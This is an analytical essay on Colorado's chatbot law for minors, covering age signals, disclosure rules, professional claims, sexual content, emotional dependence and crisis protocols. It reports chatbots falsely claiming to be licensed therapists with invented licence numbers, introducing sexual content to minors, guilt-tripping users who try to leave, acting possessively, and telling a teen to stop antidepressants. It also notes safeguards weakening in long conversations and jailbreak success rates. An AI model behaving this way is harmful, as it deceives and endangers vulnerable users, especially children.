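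From 1 July 2028, an adult who sets up a phone or computer, or a parent who sets one up for a child, must give the user's birthday, age or age bracket. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. An app must request this "age signal" when the user first opens it or creates an account. The deadline for devices set up before 1 July 2028 is 1 January 2029.

Nobody has to check the age a user gives, although the Colorado Politics headline uses the word "verification". If a 14-year-old sets up her own phone and claims to be 30, every app will receive a signal that she is an adult. Apps will also receive an adult signal when a child borrows a parent's tablet, and the law does not make the app's developer liable in that case.

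The signal should still matter a great deal under the chatbot law, because an app that receives one "is deemed to have knowledge" of the user's age range. If the signal gives a range of 13 to 15, the chatbot company would struggle to claim it didn't know the user was a minor. The company is deemed to know this however the user reaches the app, including through its website. But a chatbot that exists only as a website would get no signal, since the signal law covers apps from app stores.

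The company's duty is harder to determine when the signal indicates an adult. Under SB26-051, developers must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing information" that it is wrong, the same phrase that the department uses for the chatbot law. SB26-051 also states that its requirements do not oblige developers to acquire other data about age. A chatbot company might conclude that an adult signal is enough, but the department's draft would require more. Operators would have to use the signals but could not ignore "other reliable evidence", which sounds like a lower bar than clear and convincing evidence. They would also have to keep reassessing ages from conversations and behaviour.

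I think the department has the stronger argument, at least on the duty to keep estimating. The statement that developers need no other data limits only what SB26-051 itself requires, and the chatbot law imposes a separate duty. The word "reliable" is easier to challenge, and the department could avoid a dispute by using the legislature's phrase instead. The chatbot duties begin 18 months before the signals do, so companies will need other methods first.

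### Two objections

One objection is that the act lets companies overlook children they would prefer not to identify. A teenager who chats without an account leaves little data, and one who only seems young may never produce evidence that a court would call clear and convincing. On this view, lawmakers should have made companies protect anyone who is probably a minor, or treat every user as a minor until the user shows otherwise.

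The act requires companies to estimate users' ages, so a company that makes no attempt breaks the law even if it doesn't know that any of its users are minors. According to the official summary, this duty covers users with and without accounts. The draft goes further by treating a failure to "ascertain or verify" a user's age as a possible sign of wilful disregard. Companies could fairly object that a law requiring estimates shouldn't punish them for not verifying.

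This reply works well against a company that refuses to look for signs of a user's age. It is less convincing when a teenager without an account asks three questions and leaves, because even an honest operator will have almost nothing to base an estimate on. The simplest remedy would be to give people without accounts the children's version by default. Adults who wanted the full version could sign in, though they would lose some anonymity.

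Privacy advocates can object that the law pushes companies to learn more about all their users. An operator has to examine adults too in order to find the minors, and people talk to chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. A stolen database of selfies and passports would do more harm if it were linked to those conversations. Some adults will stop asking sensitive questions if they have to identify themselves first, which is one reason age checks face free-speech challenges.

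The draft includes some privacy protections. An operator could collect only the data it needs to establish age, could not use that data for anything else unless the law required it, and should delete it after the minimum time needed for compliance. It could not accept only government documents as proof of age. The legislature also gave "avoiding the need for invasive identity verification methods" as one of the aims of SB26-051.

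These limits work better for documents than for profiling. A company can check a passport, record "over 18" and delete the image. It can't so easily delete the evidence behind a behavioural estimate, because the same draft requires it to reassess that estimate using previous interactions, payment methods and the content of conversations. A partial solution is to keep only the current estimate and a short reason for it. Operators already process every message to answer it, so looking for signs of age need not mean collecting new text. But building a lasting profile of the user is more intrusive than just reading messages to answer them, and the final rules should specify how much of that profile a company may keep.

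## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The act's disclosure duty and its ban on false professional claims both require honesty about what a chatbot is. Tobey and colleagues compared 12 state laws and list both requirements among the common themes.

In the House debate of 20 April, Representative Camacho argued for such rules by saying that chatbots, unlike a real person, "operate under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user", according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. The contrast is strongest with doctors and therapists, since strangers online also owe teenagers few legal duties.

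### The two disclosure rules

The House version of 20 April, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, has one disclosure rule for minors and another for all users.

| | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must disclose | That the user is interacting with AI that is "artificially generated and not human" | That the service is AI |
| At the start | At the beginning of each interaction, if the operator uses timed notices | At the beginning of the first interaction each day |
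| During a long conversation | A permanent label on a screen, an "intermittent" audio notice if there is no screen, or a notice at least every three hours | A notice at least every three hours, or a permanent visible label |
| When the user asks | Always | Always |

The Senate committee's amendment L.019, in the Colorado General Assembly's text, left both rules alone, though later Senate amendments may have changed them.

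According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's note on the enacted bill, operators must disclose "repetitively and responsively" to users in general. Minors are users too, so a company apparently can't wait for a child to ask, although the "or" in the note's summary of the duty toward minors ("persistently, repetitively, or responsively") might suggest otherwise if read alone.

The House version doesn't specify how often "intermittent" notices must come under the audio option, but the overlapping rule for all users allows no more than three hours between notices.

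The duty to answer applies to any prompt about whether the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. If a user interrupts a fantasy story to ask a character whether a real person is typing, the chatbot has to break character for at least one message. The introduced bill applied the duty to questions about whether the service was "human or artificially sentient", but Camacho's floor amendment L.007 replaced those words. A user who asks "Are you conscious?", a question philosophers haven't settled, would clearly have triggered the duty under the introduced wording but might not under the amended one.

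### A seven-hour conversation

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose age the operator knows, chats without a break from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. If the operator uses a permanent label, it stays on her screen for all seven hours without interrupting her. Because the label is there when she starts, it should also satisfy the daily opening notice in the rule for all users.

If the operator uses timed notices instead, she gets one at 1 p.m., 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. At a message a minute, she would send 420 messages and see three notices. On a speaker without a screen, she would hear the notice at the same times, unless the operator chose to repeat it more often.

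Suppose she asks at 3:30 p.m. whether she is talking to a person. The chatbot must tell her that it is AI, whichever method the operator uses. The House version doesn't settle whether this answer restarts the three-hour clock. If it does, as the operator could argue, the next notice is due at 6:30 p.m. Otherwise, she still gets the notices at 4 p.m. and 7 p.m.

An adult in the same unbroken conversation would get the same three timed notices. The two rules differ more for people who chat in short bursts. A minor who opens the app ten times in a day for 20 minutes each time would get ten timed notices, while an adult with the same habits would get only one. But a company that puts a permanent label on everybody's screen can treat adults and minors almost identically, so this part of the law gives minors fairly little extra protection.

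### How disclosure to adults became unconditional

The Colorado General Assembly's 19 February text of the introduced bill required disclosure to adults only if "a reasonable person would be misled" into thinking they were talking to a human. Somebody who downloads a companion app advertised as an AI friend knows what it is, so the company could easily have argued that no reasonable user was misled and that it owed adults no notice.

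The condition would still have applied to chatbots that hid what they were, and people need help recognizing those. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time and then choose which was human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time.

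The House removed the condition, so an operator must tell every user that they are talking to a machine, even when that is obvious. Some of these notices are pointless, but companies don't have to guess what a reasonable person would believe, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove it.

The introduced bill had weaker disclosure rules for children than for misled adults. For children, companies could choose between a permanent label, timed notices and an answer to a direct question, so a company could have complied by telling only the children who asked. A misled adult would have received an opening notice, repeated notices and an answer. The House changed the rule for children to require the answer and either the label or the timed notices.

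### Claims to be a professional

The ban on false professional claims covers a chatbot's advertising, its interface and its outputs. The House narrowed the conduct that the ban prohibits and changed its list of professions.

| | Introduced bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Using words that "indicate" or "imply" the claim | "Knowingly or recklessly" using words that state it |
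| Professions in both | Licensed health-care and legal professionals | The same |
| Other professions | Licensed accountants; certified financial fiduciaries or planners | Licensed, certified or registered mental health professionals; qualified dietitians |

The enacted law seems to follow the House. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the act bans "stating" that output comes from, is endorsed by, or is equivalent to the services of these professionals, and the final fiscal note lists health-care, legal, mental health and dietary professionals. The new list suits a law about vulnerable users, since a teenager with an eating disorder is more likely to be harmed by a chatbot posing as a dietitian than by one posing as an accountant.

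A chatbot character called "Therapist" that asks a user about her childhood and offers sympathy might have broken the law under the introduced bill by its name alone, because the name implies a professional service. The company has a good defence under the House version if the character has never stated that it is licensed or equivalent to someone who is.

Then the user asks whether it is a real therapist, and it replies that it is a licensed psychologist with ten years' experience. That is a false statement about a listed profession, so the remaining question is whether the operator acted knowingly or recklessly. The operator may not know about one sentence among millions, but recklessness roughly means going ahead despite a serious risk that one is aware of, and this risk is well known. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that therapist characters made by Instagram users had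 invented licence numbers when asked for their credentials. An operator that hosts such characters today and never tests what they claim would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk. A disclaimer above the chat would help the operator show that it had taken some care, but wouldn't make the character's statement true.

The same test applies to advertisements. "As good as seeing a licensed therapist" states equivalence, while "the therapist in your pocket" arguably only implies it. Removing "implies" probably matters more than adding "knowingly or recklessly", because a company writes its slogans deliberately and can word them to suggest equivalence without stating it. The narrower word can be defended, however, because a chatbot that correctly explains a drug's side effects in a confident tone might "imply" medical authority to some readers. A company worried about penalties could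 respond by making the chatbot refuse ordinary health questions.

The House text prohibits false claims of professional standing but doesn't restrict the advice itself. This is narrower than the ban on "acting as" a medical or behavioural health provider that The Center Square reported. The "therapist" character that told Parents Together's supposed 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants could give the same dangerous advice without breaking this rule, as long as it never claimed to be a licensed professional. Tennessee's law similarly prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to the law firm Orrick's survey *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

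Colorado legislators addressed other aspects of AI therapy in separate bills. *House Bill 26-1195* bars therapists from using AI to record or transcribe a session unless they have told the client in writing beforehand. News From The States reported, before the governor had acted on House Bill 26-1139, that the bill would stop health insurance from paying for therapy provided by AI. Those provisions concern therapists and insurers, so they wouldn't apply to a companion app that a teenager uses for free.

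### Whether reminders change anything

Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a press release on the signing, lists disclosure first among the things the law does. Experiments suggest that disclosure can have a very large effect on people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it didn't disclose that it was a machine, but disclosing this before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%.

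Unlike those customers, most users of ChatGPT or Character.AI knew that it was AI when they opened the app. Studies of emotional support provide better evidence about these users, and their results are mixed.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) asked 98 people to talk with a partner about either their feelings or facts. They told some participants that the partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings helped participants more than talking about facts, and it helped about equally whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a person. With only 98 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

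Matan Rubin and colleagues did find a difference in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants who believed a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than those who saw an AI label. The sample makes this much stronger evidence than the 2018 study. It is less clear whether the effect is good for Colorado, since a label that makes a chatbot less comforting might weaken an unhealthy attachment or take comfort from a person who has little of it.

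Labels seem to do less to stop a chatbot from influencing what people think. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by about 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Policy messages differ greatly from a character's advice to a lonely teenager, but the result suggests that people who know the source of a message won't necessarily discount it.

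None of these experiments repeated a reminder to people who had spent months with a companion chatbot, the main situation the law addresses. The case of Sewell Setzer, the Florida 14-year-old, comes closer. The New York Times reported in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024) that he knew the character he talked to wasn't a real person, and that a message above every chat reminded users that what characters said was made up. His case shows that a child can read a permanent notice, believe it and still become deeply attached, though one case can't show how many other children such a message helped.

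Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026) that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them. A reminder might therefore encourage users to confide more, and deepen the attachment it was meant to weaken. They also worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone if the chatbot is their only source of support. In the worst case, they suggest, it could feed a wish to leave this world and join the chatbot.

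Laestadius and colleagues had earlier analysed 582 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika, in *Too Human and Not Human Enough*. Some users felt responsible for the chatbot's supposed needs even though they knew it was software. People who post on a forum aren't typical users, and the analysis didn't test reminders. It is stronger evidence that people can be attached to a chatbot they know is software than that reminders cause harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on when reminders should appear and when companies should pause them.

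Supporters of disclosure can reply that the possible harm is a reason to choose the form of the notice carefully, not to omit it. A timed pop-up might appear just after a user has written that she wants to die, and the House version has no provision for delaying it. A permanent label wouldn't interrupt in this way. Users will probably stop noticing it eventually, which makes it less likely to upset them but also less likely to help. Disclosure is still worth having for people whom a chatbot might fool, and it costs companies almost nothing.

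Children may need a different message. In a 2012 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend time with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which researchers secretly controlled. Most believed that it had feelings and could be a friend, although they could see that it was a robot. The 15-year-olds believed this less strongly than the younger children, but more than half still saw it as a social being with a mind. A notice that a chatbot is "not human" wouldn't correct that belief. The act separately restricts chatbots from telling minors that they are human or sentient, but the House version doesn't require the notice to explain that software can produce "I missed you" when nobody has missed the child. An operator could add that explanation voluntarily.

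## Sexual content, emotional dependence and rewards

Besides requiring a notice that a chatbot isn't human, the act bans certain rewards for minors, requires measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and gives children and parents control over some settings. These duties apply once the operator knows that a user is under 18. Under amendment L.020, which the Senate committee adopted, an operator that estimates a user is a minor is treated as knowing it.

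### Points and rewards

The House version bars operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent of increasing their use of a chatbot. The introduced bill had the same rule.

The concern about unpredictable rewards goes back to animal experiments. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), by the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, describes experiments in which pigeons got food for pecking a disc. When food came after a fixed number of pecks, the birds paused after each meal. When the number varied around an average, they pecked fast with few pauses and kept going for a long time after the food stopped. Any peck could bring food, and a long gap didn't mean the food had stopped. Slot machines also pay out after a varying number of plays. An app that gives a badge after every 50 messages creates a natural place to stop, which is missing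 if the badge can come after anywhere from 5 to 95 messages.

The evidence on people is weaker. David Zendle and Paul Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 video game players and found that those who spent more on "loot boxes", which contain random prizes, had more severe gambling problems. But the gambling problems may have led people to buy more loot boxes, rather than the reverse.

The House wording might not cover streaks, which reward a child for chatting every day, because they are predictable. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, reported in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rewarded streaks with clothing for its companion characters and upgrades to the "relationship". If users can see in advance what each day unlocks, xAI could argue that the intervals are predictable. The act's official summary mentions only points or rewards "to encourage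 engagement", which would cover streaks, but summaries often leave out conditions.

Chatbots can also keep users talking without offering points. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the chatbot had more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A guilt-inducing message is hardly a "similar reward", so Colorado would have to treat it as simulated emotional dependence.

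### Sexual content

The House version requires measures to stop a chatbot from depicting sexually explicit conduct in words, images or sound, from telling a minor to engage in it, and from having erotic interactions with a minor. The definition of "sexually explicit conduct" comes from the federal law on child sexual abuse images and covers sexual acts and lewd displays of the genitals. It doesn't cover flirting or kissing, though the rules on emotional dependence cover some romantic role-play.

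Companies haven't always tried to prevent such role-play. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about internal Meta documents that approved of assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". According to the letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), some of these children were eight. Meta told Reuters, which had obtained the documents, that the passages were mistakes and that it had removed them.

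Blocking requests for sexual material isn't enough, because the chatbot may introduce it, as one did in Juliana Peralta's logs. The Colorado Attorney General's consumer alert *Social AI Chatbots* (2025) warned parents that even innocuous prompts can lead to inappropriate content. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of the companion app Replika and found 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot, sometimes after the user had told it to stop. We can't tell from negative reviews how common this is, but 800 complaints are too many to dismiss as a rare glitch.

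L.020 excludes "evidence-based medical information" and factual descriptions of reproductive health care from the definition of sexually explicit conduct. Without that exclusion, a cautious company might have blocked a 15-year-old's questions about contraception.

The Senate also added "intimate digital depictions" to the list of prohibited outputs. *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier act, uses the phrase for realistic but false images of a person's intimate body parts or of the person in certain sexual acts. If the chatbot act uses the phrase in the same way, an operator must try to stop its chatbot from giving a minor a fake nude made from a classmate's photo.

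The Senate's largest addition came from Kyle Mullica, a Thornton Democrat who represents Juliana's mother. According to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), his amendment required chatbots to shut down any conversation that turned sexual, even if the user hadn't prompted the change. The official summary describes a narrower requirement, a protocol to "stop engaging" after a user prompt about sexual conduct with a minor. Under that wording, an unprompted sexual message from the chatbot wouldn't trigger the protocol, but the child's reply might, since even "please stop" is arguably a prompt about the sexual conduct the chatbot proposed.

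The protocol could also fail children who report abuse. A child who tells a chatbot that an adult is abusing her has sent a prompt about sexual conduct with a minor, and a chatbot that responded only by ending the conversation would leave her without help. A well-designed protocol would end sexual role-play but respond to a report of abuse with a hotline number and advice to tell a trusted adult.

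### Emotional dependence and isolation

The introduced bill required measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence. The House extended this to "isolation from real-world supports", and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff list isolation among the subjects of the enacted law. For example, a chatbot would simulate dependence by saying "I get so lonely when you're gone" and encourage isolation by saying "your friends don't understand you like I do".

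Read literally, "simulates emotional dependence" describes a chatbot that pretends to need the child. A child can also come to depend on a chatbot that is patient, kind and available at any hour, but it is less clear that such a chatbot simulates anything. The staff's description, "emotional dependence between an AI service and minors", suggests a concern with both kinds of dependence.

The House version gives three examples of what operators must try to prevent: claims that the chatbot is human or sentient, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor. L.020 replaced "sexual innuendo" with "companionship", a much broader term that arguably covers a chatbot saying "I'm here for you". If the Senate's later floor amendments kept that word, operators must try to stop companion chatbots from offering minors the companionship they were built to offer, and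 some will find it easier to exclude minors. The House had rejected more specific language, including amendment L.011 on "grooming behavior" and a ban on encouraging children to keep things from their parents, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Amendment to Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2026) would have revived.

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship vary with the question asked. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, although 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn about chatbots in general and found that 64% used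 them, but only 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

Healthier Colorado wrote in *Colorado General Assembly Sends Conversational AI Safety Bill to Governor’s Desk* (2026) that about 16% of teenagers use AI "almost constantly". This seems to misread Pew's figure, which also included teenagers who used chatbots several times a day; only 4% chose "almost constantly".

Several studies link heavy use to worse wellbeing. Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively and disclosed a lot about themselves. But people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, so some of the unhappiness probably began before they used it.

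Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the experiment can't show that heavy use caused these problems. Personal conversations, which they did assign, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence compared with open-ended ones. This doesn't fit well with the view that intimate subjects are the main danger.

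There is also evidence of benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person. But a child who gets that relief from a chatbot every night may have less reason to call a friend, and short experiments on adults can't show whether that happens.

The most relevant study for Colorado's wording may be *I Am Here for You* (2025), by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues. They showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. One version used affectionate, first-person language, and the other stressed that the chatbot wasn't human. The children more often preferred the affectionate version, and those who did had more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and peers than the others. This suggests that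 the language Colorado restricts appeals most to the children legislators were most worried about, although preferring a transcript isn't the same as depending on a chatbot.

### Privacy and parental tools

The House version requires operators to let minors decide whether a chatbot remembers past conversations to personalize later ones, and whether the operator may use their data to train it. Turning memory off makes a chatbot less like a friend, which may weaken a minor's attachment to it. It may also leave the chatbot without useful warning signs, such as a message about self-harm from the previous week.

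Parents get tools to manage their child's privacy and account settings. The introduced bill required these tools for children under 13, but for teenagers only "as appropriate, based on relevant risks". The House deleted that condition, which left two rules with the same content. The Colorado General Assembly's amendment L.019 then merged them into one rule for all minors.

The House version doesn't require companies to show parents what their children write. This is sensible, because a teenager may ask a chatbot about her sexuality or about violence at home. OpenAI took the same approach in September 2025, when it introduced controls that let parents set quiet hours and switch off memory, voice and image generation, but not read conversations. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, got around the controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Parental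 tools also can't help parents who don't know their child uses the app, such as Juliana's, who had never heard of Character.AI.

Operators must also follow the Colorado Privacy Act. According to Ungovr's *Colorado*, a guide to state laws, that act has required consent since October 2025 before companies use minors' data for targeted advertising, profiling or design features that extend engagement. The consent requirement could apply to a personalized streak that the ban on unpredictable rewards doesn't cover.

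### How companies can comply

Companies usually combine several safeguards. During training, they reward the model for declining sexual role-play and for encouraging users to see friends and family. They then add hidden instructions to a minor's conversations, such as to avoid romance. A separate program called a classifier scores each draft reply for sexual or manipulative content and blocks replies that score above a chosen threshold. A teen mode combines these safeguards with stricter settings. Replika, which admits only adults, told 404 Media that it uses age checks at sign-up and proactive content filters.

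Filters can be very effective, but they cost money. In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers designed to stop its Claude model from helping people make chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by about 24%. Sexual and emotional content is harder to define than weapons instructions. "Come closer" could be part of a ghost story or a seduction, so a classifier that sees one message at a time will often misjudge it. Checking the whole conversation is more accurate but costs more.

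A chatbot may follow its instructions less reliably in a long conversation. A language model predicts what comes next from everything in the conversation so far. After hundreds of increasingly romantic messages, another romantic message is a likely continuation, and a short instruction at the beginning may have less influence. If the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can process, the software may also drop early messages, including one in which the user gave her age. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew.

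In April 2025 Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one in 5,000. Even at that rate, a teenager who received 100 replies a day, or 3,000 over the 30 days, would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one sexual reply (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰) if every reply carried the same risk. The risk surely varies in ways the average doesn't show. Most teenagers who ask about homework will see nothing sexual, while a few in long role-plays may see a great deal.

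### Tests with simulated teenagers

Meta gave its figure in response to a Wall Street Journal investigation, in which reporters held hundreds of test conversations with its chatbots. They found that some would engage in sexual role-play with users who presented themselves as minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and said it had added safeguards. Meta was right that testers who push for bad behaviour can't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. But teenagers also push for it, and the tests can show whether a safeguard holds when they do.

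The Parents Together test of Character.AI gives some idea of which harms are most common in extended role-play. Its researchers logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation or addiction. Character.AI had already introduced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024, so a teen mode alone does not guarantee safety.

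The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for programmers and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. That percentage is weak evidence about teen modes, because the interface doesn't apply the protections of a teenager's account and OpenAI introduced its parental controls and age prediction after these tests.

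Common Sense Media's test of Grok, which ended in January 2026, is more recent and more relevant. The testers used teenage accounts and found that Grok produced sexual and violent material even in its "Kids Mode". One companion, "Good Rudy", was meant to be suitable for children but became sexually explicit as testing went on. Other companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends, which is close to what Colorado means by isolation from real-world supports. The test covered only one company's product, and xAI may have fixed some of the problems since.

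### The dispute over "technically feasible"

How hard a company must work to prevent such failures depends on a phrase that changed as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Duty toward known minors | Introduced bill | House version | Official summary of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent sexual content | "Reasonable measures" | "Technically feasible measures" | "Technically feasible measures" |
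| Prevent simulated emotional dependence | "Reasonable measures" | "Reasonable measures" | "Technically feasible measures" |
| Stop engaging after certain sexual prompts | Absent | Absent | A protocol, with neither phrase |
| Give no banned points or rewards | No qualifying phrase | No qualifying phrase | No qualifying phrase |
| Offer privacy and account tools | "As appropriate, based on relevant risks" for the parents of teenagers; otherwise no qualifying phrase | No qualifying phrase | No qualifying phrase |

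House amendment L.008 introduced the "technically feasible" wording for sexual content only. The legislature's summary of the act applies that wording to emotional dependence as well, but Wilson reported in October 2026 that the law uses both phrases, with "reasonable measures" for preventing harm. The wording for sexual content is not in doubt, but companies would need to check the signed text to know which standard governs emotional dependence.

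Montoya argues that "technically feasible" lets companies decide what they can do. In a statement before the Senate vote, she said that if companies can't stop their products from exploiting children, "they need to keep them off the shelves". Lori Schott, another parent campaigning for a stronger law, called the phrase a "get-out-of-jail card" for large technology companies. Her daughter Annalee, who had been addicted to social media, died by suicide in 2020. Mullica voted for an amendment to address the objection, but it failed.

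Healthier Colorado reads the same words in almost the opposite way. It says the standard gives companies no deference and depends only on whether a system is capable of doing something, regardless of cost or operational difficulty. That would make it stricter than "reasonable measures", which normally lets a court weigh the expense of a precaution against the harm it prevents. For example, a start-up might argue that a classifier is unreasonable because it raises computing costs by 24%, but could hardly argue that it is technically infeasible.

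*American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a US Supreme Court case about a limit on cotton dust in factories, gives this reading some support. The court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that the regulator didn't have to weigh costs against benefits. But the regulator had also considered whether the industry could afford the limit, and the decision doesn't bind Colorado's courts when they interpret a state law.

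However, Healthier Colorado's reading is hard to apply consistently. Closing a chatbot to every known minor is always technically feasible, and it would prevent all sexual output to them. If cost and practicality never mattered, the act would require companies to ban known minors, and its detailed rules for minors' accounts would have little purpose. A court would therefore probably allow some practical limits on what companies must do, and companies would argue about how far those limits go.

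The parents' reading also has a problem, because "technically feasible" describes the measures a company must take, not the result. A company that can't prevent every sexual reply can still install a classifier, and the act requires feasible measures even if they are imperfect. If the attorney general sued, a court would decide what was feasible, and a competitor's working safeguard would be strong evidence of that. The parents' fear is more justified where no competitor has a good safeguard, because the company will know far more than the state about what its system can do. The text also doesn't require every feasible measure, so a company might install one weak filter and claim to have complied.

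The sponsors said during the session that the wording mirrored Colorado's requirements for landlords and for companies that hold private consumer data, and that they were willing to revisit it. The comparison shows that the phrase has precedent in Colorado law, but the stakes are different for chatbots. The Colorado Privacy Act, for example, requires companies to give people their data in a readily usable format "to the extent technically feasible", and a company that fails to do so leaves someone with an inconvenient file.

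Jodeh also explained in CBS News' *Colorado AI chatbot bill signed into law restricting interactions with children* that the sponsors chose flexible language so that the law would keep up with technology. A fixed list of filters would indeed go out of date quickly, and a measure impossible in 2027 may be routine by 2029, but "reasonable measures" would have been just as flexible. The attorney general could settle much of the dispute by listing safeguards that count as feasible now, such as classifiers that check whole conversations and regular tests of long role-plays, and updating the list as better ones appear.

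## What a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide or self-harm

The House version of 20 April requires an operator to "implement a protocol" for responding to a user's prompt about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a text line or a hotline like the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. This requirement protects adults as well as children, and neither the House version nor the official summary limits it to what is "technically feasible".

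The House text of the bill defines self-harm as "intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death", so the protocol also covers a teenager who hurts herself to cope with distress but doesn't want to die.

### How the duty changed

| | Introduced bill | House version | The act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | "Reasonable efforts" to refer the user | Mandatory part of the protocol | Mandatory, according to the final fiscal note |
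| Referral to police | Does not count | Does not count | No mention in the official summary or fiscal note |
| Escalation | None | For "repeated or severe crisis indicators" | The same phrase, according to the state's draft rules |

Under the bill as introduced, a company whose chatbot ignored a suicidal message could have argued that it had made reasonable efforts. The House removed the reference to reasonable efforts, but the duty is still to implement a protocol, so a company with a good protocol could argue that missing a single message doesn't break the law.

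The escalation requirement almost certainly survived the Senate, though not every official source mentions it. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act mentions the protocol but not escalation, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final note mentions only the referral. However, the Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" and cites the subsection of the enacted law that uses the phrase. The department would have no reason to define the phrase if the Senate had deleted it.

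Under that definition, the indicators either recur throughout a user's interactions with the service or show a heightened risk according to an "evidence-based method". The final definition may differ, because the draft the department issued on 6 October is interim. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to that draft.

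Neither the House version nor the August draft specifies what a company must do when it escalates. A company could have an employee read the conversation, alert a parent, call an ambulance, or only show the hotline number in larger type. The August draft would, however, make companies describe their protocols in detail in their annual reports, including whether and when a human reviews a case.

The exclusion of police applies only to where the chatbot refers the user. It doesn't stop a company from calling the emergency services itself, and the draft would have companies explain when they do so. The exclusion makes sense for referrals, because people who expect the police to come to their home may stop confiding in anyone.

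The House text requires evidence-based methods only for measuring suicidal thoughts and self-harm in the annual report. Healthier Colorado overstated this requirement in May when it wrote that the bill "mandates evidence-based response protocols". The draft definition would also require evidence-based methods for judging which cases are severe, but a company could still choose an untested response.

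### From a message to a response

A chatbot first has to recognize the risk. The crudest method is to check messages against a list of words, which would catch "suicide" but miss "everyone would be better off without me". It might also flag "this homework is killing me". Larger companies use classifiers trained on labeled examples of risky messages.

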